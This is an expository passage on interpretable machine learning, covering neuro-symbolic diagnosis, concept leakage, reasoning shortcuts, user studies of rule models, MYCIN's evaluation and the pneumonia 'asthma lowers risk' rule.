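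Under US credit law, a refusal notice need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, according to the official commentary on the regulation. The notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that hers was too short. Selbst and Barocas propose that organisations also document how they built the model, including why they chose the target and the data and what alternatives they considered. For the felt pads, such a record might show whether anyone had checked that they still predicted repayment among renters. A regulator could then question the record, although a company could also write a tidy one after the fact.

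### When a neural network decides whether a condition holds

A lender can look up "late on a payment" in its accounts. "Face droops on one side" requires somebody, or something, to look at a face. Neuro-symbolic systems give that job to a neural network and then apply readable rules to its answer. Weitkämper, Avila and colleagues (2026), in *Deep probabilistic logic programming for diagnostic reasoning from incomplete information*, built a small proof of concept for detecting strokes. It works as follows:

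1. The user reports any weakness, numbness, speech trouble or vision trouble, and supplies a photograph of the face.
2. A neural network turns the photograph into a number between 0 and 1.
3. The program treats that number as the probability that the condition "facial palsy" is true.
4. Rules combine this condition with the reported symptoms and produce a probability of stroke or of a transient ischaemic attack, often called a mini-stroke.

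The shortest version has six rules. One of them gives a 71% probability to anyone with both speech trouble and facial palsy. For a person whose only reported symptom is speech trouble, no other rule can apply, so

probability of stroke = 0.71 × probability of facial palsy.

The result is 64% if the network's number is 0.9 and 7% if it is 0.1. Anyone can redo the multiplication, but the difference between these results comes entirely from the photograph, and the rules don't show how the network turned it into a number.

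The network misclassified one test image, an accuracy of 99.87%. That figure may overstate its performance, because the dataset included flipped, rotated and rescaled images, so versions of the same face could have ended up in both the training and the test sets. Weitkämper and colleagues tested their six rules only against their own fuller model, which they had built from published statistics, and not on patients. For speech trouble with no other symptom, the fuller model gives a stroke probability of about 6%, while the six rules give zero. The researchers warn that rounding small risks down to zero may be unacceptable in practice.

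A probability printed in a model can still be partly a guess. In the fuller model, the rate of facial palsy among people without a stroke is 0.5%. The survey behind that figure asked about facial palsy and speech trouble in a single question. One percent of people answered yes, and the researchers split the 1% equally between the two symptoms. If facial palsy accounted for only a fifth of it, a drooping face would be about two and a half times as strong evidence of a stroke as it is in the model. A doctor reading "0.005" in the program can't tell that it is half of a combined figure.

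*Encoding Discordance in the Alzheimer's Disease A/T/N Framework* describes a similar division of work, in which a neural network estimates from brain scans whether nerve tissue has degenerated and a symbolic module combines this estimate with other biomarkers. But a system called "neuro-symbolic" doesn't always have readable rules. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) use the term for a system that adds information from a medical vocabulary to the inputs of black-box models, which then predict deaths from heart failure. SHAP and a language model produce the explanation afterwards, so it is post hoc, like those in the previous section.

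Researchers who favour neuro-symbolic systems claim faithfulness for only part of the pipeline. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, write that the explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but don't explain how the network produced its symbols. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) calls the symbolic record "faithful by construction" and the account of the neural part a best effort, and recommends that audit records distinguish the two. For the stroke system, that would mean marking the multiplication as certain and "facial palsy: 0.9" as the network's estimate.

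### Concept leakage

In a concept bottleneck model, a network scores conditions that people can understand, called concepts, and a second stage predicts the outcome from those scores. A score may also carry information about the outcome that isn't part of the concept it is named for, which is called leakage.

Suppose a network scores moles for "irregular border" and has also learned to recognise melanoma from the colour of the mole. It might give melanomas a border score of 0.83 and equally irregular but harmless moles a score of 0.79. The second stage can learn to use this difference. A dermatologist would see a high score for an irregular border in both cases and would not know that the diagnosis depended on colour.

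Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the formal condition for this kind of leakage:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's representation of it, and Y is the outcome. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds when the network's version of "irregular border" is more informative about melanoma than the actual border is. Since leakage doesn't make the model's predictions worse, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that it can be hard to detect from performance.

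In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined the source of concept models' accuracy on the field's standard test, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labelled for features such as beak shape. They first trained classifiers on the labels a person had given each photograph. With 112 features per bird, the best classifier named the species correctly 37.5% of the time. Two widely used concept models, which are supposed to identify species from the same features, scored 73% and 77%.

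Some of the extra accuracy may be legitimate, because only one person labelled each photograph and a network can pick up shades of colour that a yes-or-no label loses. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as a reference point rather than a ceiling. They then blurred the part of the bird that each concept describes. In the more accurate model, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random patch. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of these tests, so the model was reacting to the missing part in a way that barely showed in the scores a user would read.

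Much of this is due to how the networks are trained. Researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same feature labels, by majority vote, even if the bird's legs aren't visible. A network can then score perfectly on "leg colour" by recognising the species and outputting its usual features. When Saralajew and colleagues built a model that had to score each concept from a small patch of the image, it still scored many body, wing and tail features from the head.

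Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is useful. If a list of animal features leaves out "scales", a model restricted to the list will identify reptiles poorly, and real lists nearly always leave something out. He argues that a model can use the extra information and still respond properly when a person corrects its concepts, if it has been trained to handle corrections. He adds that with an incomplete list, even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions. Here he concedes too little to the critics, because although a leak-free model without "scales" would misclassify reptiles, a reader could see everything its second stage had used and work out why.

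### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also learn the wrong meaning for a condition. This is a particular danger when developers train it only on final answers to avoid the expense of labelling every condition in every image. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will still stop the car whenever it should. Getting correct answers from wrongly learned symbols is called a reasoning shortcut. If engineers later put the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive at a pedestrian.

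Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, show how to count the possible shortcuts. Let g be a real situation, α(g) the situation that the network reports, and β the rule. In a simplified setting, the network can learn any α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

A red light and a pedestrian can each be present or absent, which gives four situations. The network must report "neither" correctly, because any other report would stop the car. It can confuse the other three situations with one another, since all of them mean "stop". That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every answer right. One of them reports every situation correctly, and the other 26 are shortcuts. More photographs of the same four situations wouldn't rule out any shortcuts. Also training the network on a second task, where only pedestrians matter,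 would leave 4 of the 27 ways. The three remaining shortcuts misreport only the light, and only when a pedestrian is present.

The 2023 paper also ran a test on real driving scenes, with 21 conditions and four possible actions. The test used DeepProbLog, the same software as the stroke system. The researchers measured performance with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

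| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Correct actions and conditions | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Of the two systems, the one that made better driving decisions was worse at recognizing what was on the road. Labels for the conditions helped a great deal but didn't solve the problem, partly because some of the labels were poor. On an artificial task of adding handwritten digits, where the training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, one system scored 98.1 on the sums and 0.3 on the digits.

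*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) still describes these shortcuts as invisible in the final answers. The stroke system avoids the most obvious cause of such shortcuts because its network learned from faces labelled for palsy. But Weitkämper and colleagues suggest that developers could later train the network and the rules together on patients' data. If those data recorded only who had a stroke, "facial palsy" could come to mean any visible feature that predicts a stroke, such as old age.

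### Whether a visible middle layer still helps

Defenders of these systems can accept all of this and still prefer them to a single large network. If the stroke program reports facial palsy and the patient's face is symmetrical, a nurse can spot the error without knowing anything about neural networks. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) argues that such a shared vocabulary helps people decide when to accept an output, though it calls the problem of connecting symbols to data "far from being solved". Marra and colleagues add that users can correct a wrong symbol and see the prediction change.

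In *NeRD*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested such corrections on 395 images of skin lesions. Their model identifies about six findings per image, such as an atypical pigment network, and then classifies the lesion as melanoma or not. The researchers selected the cases in which both the diagnosis and at least one finding were wrong, and replaced the wrong findings with the dataset's labels. This took an average of 2.3 corrections per case and raised overall accuracy from 80.76% to 85.82%.

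That is 20 more correct diagnoses out of 73 corrected cases. The other 53 stayed wrong even though every finding the model had stated was now right. This partly supports the defenders, because the corrections separated errors of perception from errors made elsewhere. Nobody could have sorted the 73 cases this way with a large network that goes straight from image to diagnosis. The next step would be to read the rule that led from the findings to the wrong diagnosis, but this system has no such rule. Yang and colleagues used learned rules to write the model's training examples, while a language model makes the diagnosis.

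Making corrections was also easier in the experiment than it would be in a clinic, because the researchers already knew which diagnoses were wrong. A dermatologist would have to check findings on every patient or guess which ones to check. Leakage could also make the corrections unreliable. If the score for "curved beak" has come to mean "probably an albatross", a person who changes it after looking at the beak also unintentionally gives the second stage information about the species. Saralajew and colleagues point out this risk but did not test corrections directly.

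The most direct safeguard is to test the network's conditions separately against labelled examples, as Weitkämper and colleagues did for facial palsy. Labelling takes a lot of work when there are many conditions, and the 2025 overview of reasoning shortcuts lists less laborious remedies as an open problem. A hospital considering a stroke tool could at least ask how often the tool's "facial palsy" result matches a neurologist's judgement on photographs of the hospital's own patients.

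## Experiments on whether people can read rules and notice mistakes

A judge who reads the recidivism list may correctly work out that it predicts an arrest for Marcus. She still has to decide how much weight to give that prediction, and to notice if the list is wrong about people like him. Researchers separately measure simulation (predicting what a model will output), reliance (following the model, ideally when that is warranted) and error detection (noticing that the model is wrong).

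In the largest experiment on the question, being able to work through a model's calculations did not help people notice its mistakes, though advocates of inspectable rules often expect it to. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), for example, write in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* that experts who can step through a model's calculations can catch decisions that depend on irrelevant facts.

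### Pricing apartments with a readable formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured all three abilities in the same people. They recruited 1,250 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to estimate what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as floor area and distance from the subway. Four groups also had help from a model that used either two of the facts or all eight, and was either clear, with its formula on the screen, or a black box. A fifth group had no model.

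The clear two-fact model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000,

which is close to a point score with dollars for points. The two-fact and eight-fact models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

After ten practice apartments, each participant priced twelve more. They guessed what the model would predict, saw what it did predict, and then gave their own estimate. If m is the model's prediction, g the guess and p the participant's own estimate, then

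simulation error = |m − g| and deviation from the model = |m − p|.

On ordinary apartments a small deviation is good, because the model was more accurate than the participants. But the last two apartments had one bedroom each and either two or three bathrooms, and the model overpriced both. For the one with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the two-fact formula gives

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

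The model's estimate for the same apartment with one bathroom would be $816,000. Hardly anyone would pay $700,000 for two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom home, and participants with the clear model could see how much it added per bathroom.

As the researchers had predicted, people with the clear two-fact model were the best at simulating their model. Those with the clear eight-fact model were the worst, behind the people who saw no formula. Reliance on the model hardly changed. People with the clear two-fact model said they were more confident in it than people with the eight-fact black box were in theirs, but they followed it no more closely. On ordinary apartments, all four groups with a model did better than the group without one, but they would have done better if they had copied the model's answer.

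People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who couldn't. The two-bathroom apartment had sold for $649,000, but the two-fact model predicted $1.19 million. For that apartment, people with no model gave better estimates than people who had one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why.

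| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting the three-bathroom price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, to match typical American homes | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Two-fact models only; half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

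The third experiment also measured reliance in another way. A person's final estimate may be close to the model's because the model persuaded her or because she thought so all along. Weight of advice separates the two:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |m − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. On this measure too, the clear two-fact model did no better than the eight-fact black box. Telling people that the black box's predictions came from a human expert made no difference either.

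Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed errors. One is information overload, in which the numbers in the formula distracted participants from the apartment's odd layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. People with the clear two-fact formula had guessed the prediction accurately, so their guesses were too high. People with a black box seem to have assumed that it would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and had a better number to anchor on. But the gap between the groups appeared again in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step, so this kind of anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

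The warning in the fourth experiment was a red message telling people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. It improved their estimates and essentially eliminated the clear model's disadvantage. This fits the overload account, although "overload" seems to overstate the difficulty of a formula with three numbers. The message also more or less told people to depart from the model, which might have closed the gap whatever its cause.

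Distraction seems a likelier explanation than deference to a model people understand. If deference were the cause, people with the clear two-fact model should also have followed it more closely on ordinary apartments, and they didn't. The researchers suggest flagging unusual cases, having people make their own estimate first, and hiding the formula until someone asks for it. The first two remedies would work just as well with a black-box model.

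### Tables, lists and sets

People may read some kinds of rules better than others. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) had people solve problems with decision tables, decision trees and two kinds of written rules. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables, and voted them the easiest to use.

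A decision table lays out every combination of conditions in a grid. The recidivism list looks like this as a table:

| | 0 or 1 prior offences | 2 or 3 | More than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 18 to 20 | Arrest | Arrest | Arrest |
| Woman aged 18 to 20 | No arrest | No arrest | Arrest |
| Anyone aged 21 to 23 | No arrest | Arrest | Arrest |
| Anyone aged 24 or over | No arrest | No arrest | Arrest |

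The middle column shows that the prediction for a woman with three prior offences changes twice as she gets older, which is easy to miss in the list. But a complete table is practical only for a small model, because ten yes-or-no conditions already have 1,024 combinations.

In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) compared rule sets with rule lists. They gave each of 47 Stanford students from a data-mining course either a set or a list for diagnosing diseases. Ten questions partly described a patient and asked whether the description was enough to be sure of a diagnosis. Two more asked for a written description of all the patients the model would give a particular diagnosis.

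| | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about patients | 97% | 82% |
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |

Many students overlooked the word "else" in the lists and described a rule as if it applied regardless of the rules before it. In one list, for example, a rule predicted diabetes for people over a certain age and weight, but it applied only to those who had not matched the earlier rules for lung cancer and depression.

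The comparison isn't quite fair to lists. Different algorithms had learned the set and the list, so the two differed in content as well as format. The questions also concerned whole diseases or patients with missing facts, whereas a clerk with a complete file can go down a list and stop at the first rule that fits. However, *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes a survey, sent to 70 undergraduates, in which people had to work out predictions for individual cases. Of the five kinds of rule model tested, the one that joined its rules with "else if" had the lowest accuracy.

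Rule sets are easy to understand partly because they leave out what happens when a case fits conflicting rules or none. In the system that Lakkaraju and colleagues built, a patient who fits rules for two different diseases is assigned the disease whose rule did better on the training data. A patient who fits no rule gets the most common diagnosis. Across three datasets, these fallbacks decided between 14% and 22% of cases, so a student who understood every rule could still get those cases wrong.

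### What slows readers down

Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity make a rule set hard to use. They wrote rules by hand about the food preferences or medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check someone else's recommendation, or say whether replacing one fact would change whether a recommendation was right.

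Introducing new concepts slowed people the most. A lender's rules might define a "stretched borrower" as someone with a recent missed payment and a high card balance, and use that phrase in later rules. Going from one such concept to five added around 20 seconds to an answer. Making the rules longer added around 10 seconds, but this effect was statistically clear in only one of the two domains. Repeating the same facts in several rules added a few seconds at most. Designers of rule-learning software had worked hard to avoid such repetition, which may have been the wrong problem to focus on.

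People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time, which surprised the researchers. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) argue in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that named concepts should make complicated models easier to understand, though they say they know of no psychological research that supports this. For example, a model that checks whether an odd number of five facts are true needs 16 rules without intermediate concepts and 8 with them. The experimental result and their argument could both be right, because the aliens' rules were short and the concepts new, while a doctor already knows what "antibiotic" covers.

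None of these kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, so the added complexity probably made them take longer, and a busy caseworker may not have that time. People made more mistakes on questions about replacing a fact than on questions about what the rules recommend. This is a problem for Marcus, whose case depends on what the list would predict if he had one fewer offence.

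These results also come from the better readers. The researchers kept 367 of 900 recruits and excluded 527 for failing to answer a full set of three practice questions correctly. The researchers suggest that the tasks were hard for laypeople because the models were meant for experts.

### Why a longer rule can be more convincing

Shorter models are usually easier to apply. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016), a study with 69 respondents, found that decision trees became harder to understand as they became more complex. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked which rules people find plausible, meaning acceptable as an explanation. They showed online workers 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule. In most pairs, the two rules were about equally accurate and covered similar numbers of cases. In one pair, both rules predicted that a mushroom was edible, the shorter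 from its smell alone and the longer from four details of its gills, stalk, ring and spores.

People tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms and the quality of life in cities. The rank correlations between length and plausibility were 0.37 and 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Length made no difference for the other two subjects, traffic accidents and films.

This resembles the mistake people make when they read about a politically active woman called Linda and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Preferring a longer rule, unlike the Linda judgment, can be reasonable, because an extra condition can make a prediction more accurate. But the longer rules in these pairs were generally no more accurate, and participants still found them more convincing.

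Some participants may have misread "and". In "he invited friends and colleagues", it includes people who are only friends or only colleagues, whereas in a rule both conditions must hold. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with extra screening questions in which one rule had conditions that couldn't both be true. The share of people who failed the screening rose from 11% to 31% for the city rules and from 13% to 44% for the mushroom rules. Many people evidently missed a plain error, a rule that could never apply. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules vanished for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28.

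Another reason may be that a longer rule has more chances to include a highly relevant condition. Rules seemed more plausible when they included a condition that people had separately rated as highly relevant, and the relevance of the best condition generally mattered more than the average relevance of all the conditions.

People also paid little attention to how much evidence a rule had behind it. One rule about films was right for 52% of 995 films, and a longer one was right for 53% of 55. Participants shown figures like these found a rule more plausible when the percentage was higher, but the number of films had no detectable effect. An official checking rules could likewise be reassured by padding and by patterns from a handful of cases. Siala and colleagues found a lot of such padding in the output of common software.

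### Laypeople, students and low stakes

More recent evidence is broadly consistent with the apartment experiments. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on people who classify cases with the help of AI. People given a prediction with an explanation did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people given the prediction alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average.

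Haag's analysis covers explanations in general, not rule models in particular. An average over all cases can also hide harm in unusual cases, which matters most here. If a readable model helped slightly on 95 ordinary cases and did serious harm on five unusual ones, overall performance might barely change.

Nearly all the participants in the rule and apartment experiments were online workers or students, and little depended on their answers. Doctors and loan officers know more and have more reason to be careful, but that may not be enough for them to notice mistakes. Anyone can tell that three bathrooms are too many for one bedroom, so the people who missed the inflated price probably lacked attention rather than expertise, and professionals often lack attention too. Studies with clinicians, covered in the next section, are a better guide to how professionals would do.

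The experiments also tested people who were using a model, and nobody asked them to look for faults in it. The researchers who ran the apartment study did look for faults before the experiment. They saw from the model's formula that it put far too high a value on extra bathrooms, so they chose apartments that would expose the mistake. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box. Yet seeing the formula made participants less likely to correct for the mistake when pricing an apartment.

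## What happens when medical experts check the rules

Medical experts can validate a system by judging either its recommendations for particular patients or the rules that produce them. Only judging the rules requires an inspectable model. Doctors can grade a neural network's prescriptions as easily as a colleague's, without knowing which is which.

### Judging prescriptions: the MYCIN evaluation

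The best-known test of a medical program's decisions involved MYCIN, a rule-based program that advised doctors on infections. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) examined which drugs it chose for meningitis when the laboratory had not yet identified the organism. An earlier test on blood infections had been hard to interpret because the judges weren't blinded and disagreed about the best treatment.

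A doctor who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital, choosing them to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous forms. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

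Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then evaluated the prescriptions. For each case, they wrote their own recommendation before rating each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the evaluators didn't know that one prescriber was a computer program.

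| Prescriber | "Equivalent" or "acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
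| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored two ratings out of 80 higher than the best specialist, a difference that means little with only ten cases. But it performed comparably to people who knew the field well, three of whom would have qualified as evaluators.

All the scores are surprisingly low. The evaluators rejected nearly half of what the faculty specialists prescribed. In one case MYCIN chose penicillin, as did four of the evaluators. The other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated penicillin alone unacceptable. Yu and colleagues expected more agreement on routine cases. Still, presumably only half of the panel would have approved a rule that recommended penicillin alone for patients like this one, so a rule's approval can depend a good deal on which expert checks it.

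The study's evaluators did not judge MYCIN's rules, so they could not have told whether a good prescription came from a bad rule. William Clancey, who co-wrote the study, later analysed the rules and found that they left out much of the reasoning behind them.

MYCIN never went into routine use. Its developers explain why in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. They could have tried it in a clinic with little extra work, but they expected doctors to reject it. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, often by retyping laboratory results that another Stanford computer already held. When the machine was busy, this could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors also seemed satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics. The developers admit they had also lost enthusiasm and wanted to work on newer designs. Active research on MYCIN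 ended in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge out of date.

MYCIN could explain its reasoning on request. When its developers later surveyed doctors, the doctors rated explanation as the most important requirement for a program that gives medical advice. But this ability wasn't enough to get MYCIN into a clinic, so nobody found out whether busy doctors would have read the explanations. ONCOCIN, the same group's program for planning chemotherapy, reached a clinic in 1981. Using it took five to seven minutes and replaced a form that doctors would otherwise have filled in by hand.

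### The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death

The best-known case of experts judging a rule comes from a project in Pittsburgh in the 1990s. Doctors and computer scientists wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia could safely stay at home. They had records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died. They trained several kinds of model on 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

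One of the models was a rule set. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give an example of a learned rule: if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen level in the blood is above a certain value, predict low risk. The doctors on the project wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled low-risk to die. To get there, the software chose rules that minimised

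(r × deaths among patients labelled low-risk + survivors labelled high-risk) ÷ number of patients,

where r is how many times worse it is to miss a death than to raise a false alarm. At r = 1 the rules were right about 90% of the test patients, but only because they labelled almost everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. At r = 30, 15 of the 1,521 patients labelled low-risk died, which met the doctors' target, while overall accuracy fell to 45%. The doctors had already made the model much more useful, and they didn't need to read a single rule to do it.

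Then the rule learner produced this:

HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x).

The rule meant that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist on the project, remarks in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that nobody needs a medical background to question it. When the modellers raised it at the next project meeting, the doctors said the pattern was probably real. They explained that doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients and often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

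The rule was a true description of past patients and would have been terrible advice about new ones. The records could be used to estimate

P(death | asthma, the care such patients usually receive),

but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know

P(death | asthma, treatment at home).

Suppose 8% of patients with asthma died under the usual care, but 25% would have died at home. A model trained on the records learns the 8% death rate and recommends sending home some of the people who most need a hospital bed. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the mistake, because those records would show the same 8% rate.

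The researchers already knew about this weakness in general terms. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that everyone in the database had been in hospital. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) state in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* that they had to assume a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. The readable rule identified a specific group for whom this assumption failed, patients with asthma, which is what someone repairing the model needs to know.

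Both papers list asthma among their variables, but neither reports the rule. The story comes from Caruana's later accounts, and I see no reason to doubt it. The fullest account is *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015).

But these accounts describe a conversation about one striking rule, not a systematic review of all the rules. The rule sets in the 1997 paper had between 90 and 427 rules each.

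### Why the neural network stayed out of the clinic

According to the 2015 account, neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. The usual measure of accuracy is AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On one dataset, the network's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted facts about a patient. On the 14,199 patients described above, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

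The team assumed that a network trained on the same patients had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have fixed that, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried about what else it might have learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive unusually intensive care, and a network that had picked this up would recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the asthma weight and change its sign. The team decided to go ahead only with models that people could understand.

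This decision may have sacrificed little accuracy. Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods by the share of patients who died among those predicted to survive, and all eight were within one percentage point of one another. But if a model picks out the safest 30% of 4,352 patients, one percentage point is still 13 people. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, 2005) later argued for seeking the highest possible predictive performance. Holding back a more accurate model can also harm patients, though their cases won't become well-known examples.

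### What the asthma case proves

The case is good evidence that reading a model can expose an error that ordinary testing would miss, but much weaker evidence that medical experts find the errors in rules. Computer scientists noticed this one because the rule contradicted something most people believe, and the doctors explained it.

Both groups could easily miss a less obvious version of the same error. Suppose heart failure would multiply the risk of death by five at home but only doubles it in hospital, because hospitals treat it well. Any cardiologist would agree with the model's rule that "heart failure raises risk", but the model would still send too many of these patients home. This error is harder to spot than the one with asthma because treatment shrinks the apparent effect instead of reversing it, and readers can judge an effect's direction far more easily than its size.

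There is some evidence that the original check was incomplete. Caruana and colleagues went back to the same patients with a newer type of readable model, which has the form

risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured grid that does the same for a pair of facts. The model had 56 such terms. It found the asthma pattern again and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death. The researchers suspect the same cause, early and aggressive treatment, and say that the 1990s project, which had caught the asthma pattern, hadn't recognised the other two. It isn't clear whether the doctors overlooked these two patterns or the earlier rules never contained them.

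Reading the curves also turned up an oddity in the data. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database coded both normal and missing values as zero. Other features were harder to interpret. The risk jumps at age 67, perhaps because of retirement, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat very old patients differently or perhaps by chance. Caruana and colleagues present these explanations as guesses, though a hurried reviewer might accept the first plausible one. They suggest retraining on other samples to see whether the second jump persists.

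Experts can also make the opposite mistake and remove a surprising rule that is sound. Whether a rule is sound depends partly on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired pneumonia model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care that patients actually get. A doctor who removed the asthma rule would make the insurer's predictions worse. We can't estimate from the pneumonia case how often doctors would remove sound rules, because the only rule in the story needed to be removed.

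The developers could have found the problem without readable rules. A panel like MYCIN's would very likely have objected to a recommendation to send a patient with asthma home, whatever kind of model made it. But the panel would have needed to see such a patient, and if one patient in 20 has asthma, ten randomly chosen cases will include none about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The developers could also have changed "asthma: no" to "asthma: yes" in thousands of records and watched the network's predicted risk fall. Repeating this for all 46 variables isn't much work, although it could miss patterns that depend on several facts at once. The neural network was therefore easier to check than the story suggests, at least for errors as simple as this one.

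### A preference for summaries over rules

Some more recent validation studies measure how useful people find a system's output rather than whether they can find its errors. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025) worked with 301 rules that an algorithm had extracted from a group of neural networks. The rules predict lymphedema, a swelling of the arm that can follow treatment for breast cancer. Several rules can apply to the same patient, and the researchers expected doctors and patients to struggle with them. They wrote a program that groups the rules' conditions into clinical factors, such as body mass index or smoking, and scores each factor by how widely it appears in the rules that apply.

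For four patient profiles, thirty people compared three displays: the raw rules, a chart of the factor scores and a list of the factors with percentages. They rated each display from 1 to 5 for interpretability and usefulness. The raw rules came last on both, among AI specialists and other participants alike. The other participants included health professionals and caregivers, but the researchers recruited whoever was convenient and kept no further details about them, so the number of doctors is unknown.

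The participants didn't have to find a faulty rule, predict an outcome or make a decision about a patient. Umbrico and colleagues suggest that simplifying the output doesn't undermine its accuracy, but their study didn't test this.

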